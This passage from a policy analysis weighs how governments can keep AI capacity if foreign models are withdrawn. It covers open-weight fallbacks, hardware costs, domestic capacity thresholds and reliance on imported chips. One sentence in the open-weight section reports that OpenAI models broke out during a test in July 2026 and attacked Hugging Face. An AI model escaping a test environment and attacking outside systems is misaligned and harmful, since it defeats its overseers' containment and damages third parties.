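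The evaluation covers only cyber tasks, and the gap looks much smaller for office work. In Thomson Reuters' comparison, Kimi K3 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on legal work and beat it at coding. Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 in June. A government could have used Kimi K3 instead for drafting, legal research or programming with little loss of quality, but Moonshot did not release it until after access to Fable 5 had returned.

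Cyber defence is harder to cover with open-weight models. UK AISI found that the leading ones trailed closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It made that estimate before testing Kimi K3, and it warns that open models may not match the latest jump in closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a fallback a floor rather than parity, because attackers may have better models. Open-weight models can still be enough to stop an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out during a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off.

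At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has less than half that much, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips. A single GB200 rack meets that recommendation, so almost any state could afford this fallback, but it would need to have the rack before a crisis begins.

Nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, but later versions may not be available. China could stop its companies from publishing them, and reports in July 2026 suggested that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others publicly supported open models, arguing that defenders need tools as capable as those attackers have. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should store their own copies rather than rely on a website or hosting company to provide them.

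### How much to keep at home

The three reports agree that no country can be completely independent, but they disagree about how much capacity a state should hold. Song and colleagues want a domestic baseline for national security, health care and core administration, but say that governments often overstate how large it has to be. They worry more about countries that cut themselves off from the best models in the name of sovereignty. They leave each government to work out which tasks must run domestically and how much compute they need.

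Tanner and colleagues emphasize what they call managed interdependence. They say a government should list its dependencies, from minerals to applications, spread them over several suppliers and make sure it can move its systems from one supplier to another. They accept that states often consider domestic systems essential for security, but warn that such systems may be less resilient than foreign ones or sit idle. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutions behind the report. That doesn't refute the argument, but these companies would lose business if governments ran more AI themselves.

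Woodward and Rogoyski, who wrote after the June withdrawal, ask for the most domestic capacity. They want enough to take over government and critical infrastructure work when a foreign model becomes unavailable, and put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The study of Brazil and Mexico implies a price of about $40,000 per H100. At the same price per H100e, a civil service of 500,000 would need an estimated eight racks, costing about $60 million, to handle ordinary requests at three security levels and two sites. Thirty racks, enough for one in ten staff to use agents heavily, would cost about $220 million. Giving agents to everyone would take 278 racks and $2 billion, well beyond Woodward and Rogoyski's range. None of these sums includes hospitals or power grids.

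Their position fits the evidence best, as long as the government buys for services it has listed and measured. The Tony Blair Institute published its paper in January 2026, when the withdrawal of a leading model was still hypothetical. Its advice to secure access to the best models is still sound, but the withdrawal in June showed that a customer can do little to guarantee that access.

### Which threat each threshold answers

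The four capacity thresholds protect against different things:

| Capacity threshold | Threat it answers | Threat it does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised inference | A foreign provider cuts off critical services or exposes their data | Firms and citizens lose foreign AI; the best closed models disappear |
| All domestic inference | Foreign providers cut off the whole economy | The best closed models disappear; chip imports stop for years |
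| Narrow training | Secret data leaves the country; adversaries learn how a military or industrial model behaves | Foreign general-purpose models disappear; chip imports stop |
| Frontier training | A foreign government withdraws the best models, as in June 2026 | Chip imports stop |

The two inference thresholds count toward strategic autonomy only if the operator answers to the country's own government and a stored model is ready to run. Narrow training often starts from a foreign developer's open-weight model, so it also depends on that developer, at least for the next version of the model.

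Only training its own frontier model would have made up for a country's loss of Fable 5, and almost no country can reach the compute threshold for that. A country that did would still depend on imported hardware. Even American developers rely on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

Governments can reduce the remaining threats only by negotiation. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments ask Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, and that they write guarantees of continued access into their deals for American chips and models. They cite GPS as a warning. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Europe cannot do the same in AI while its data centres run on American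 chips.
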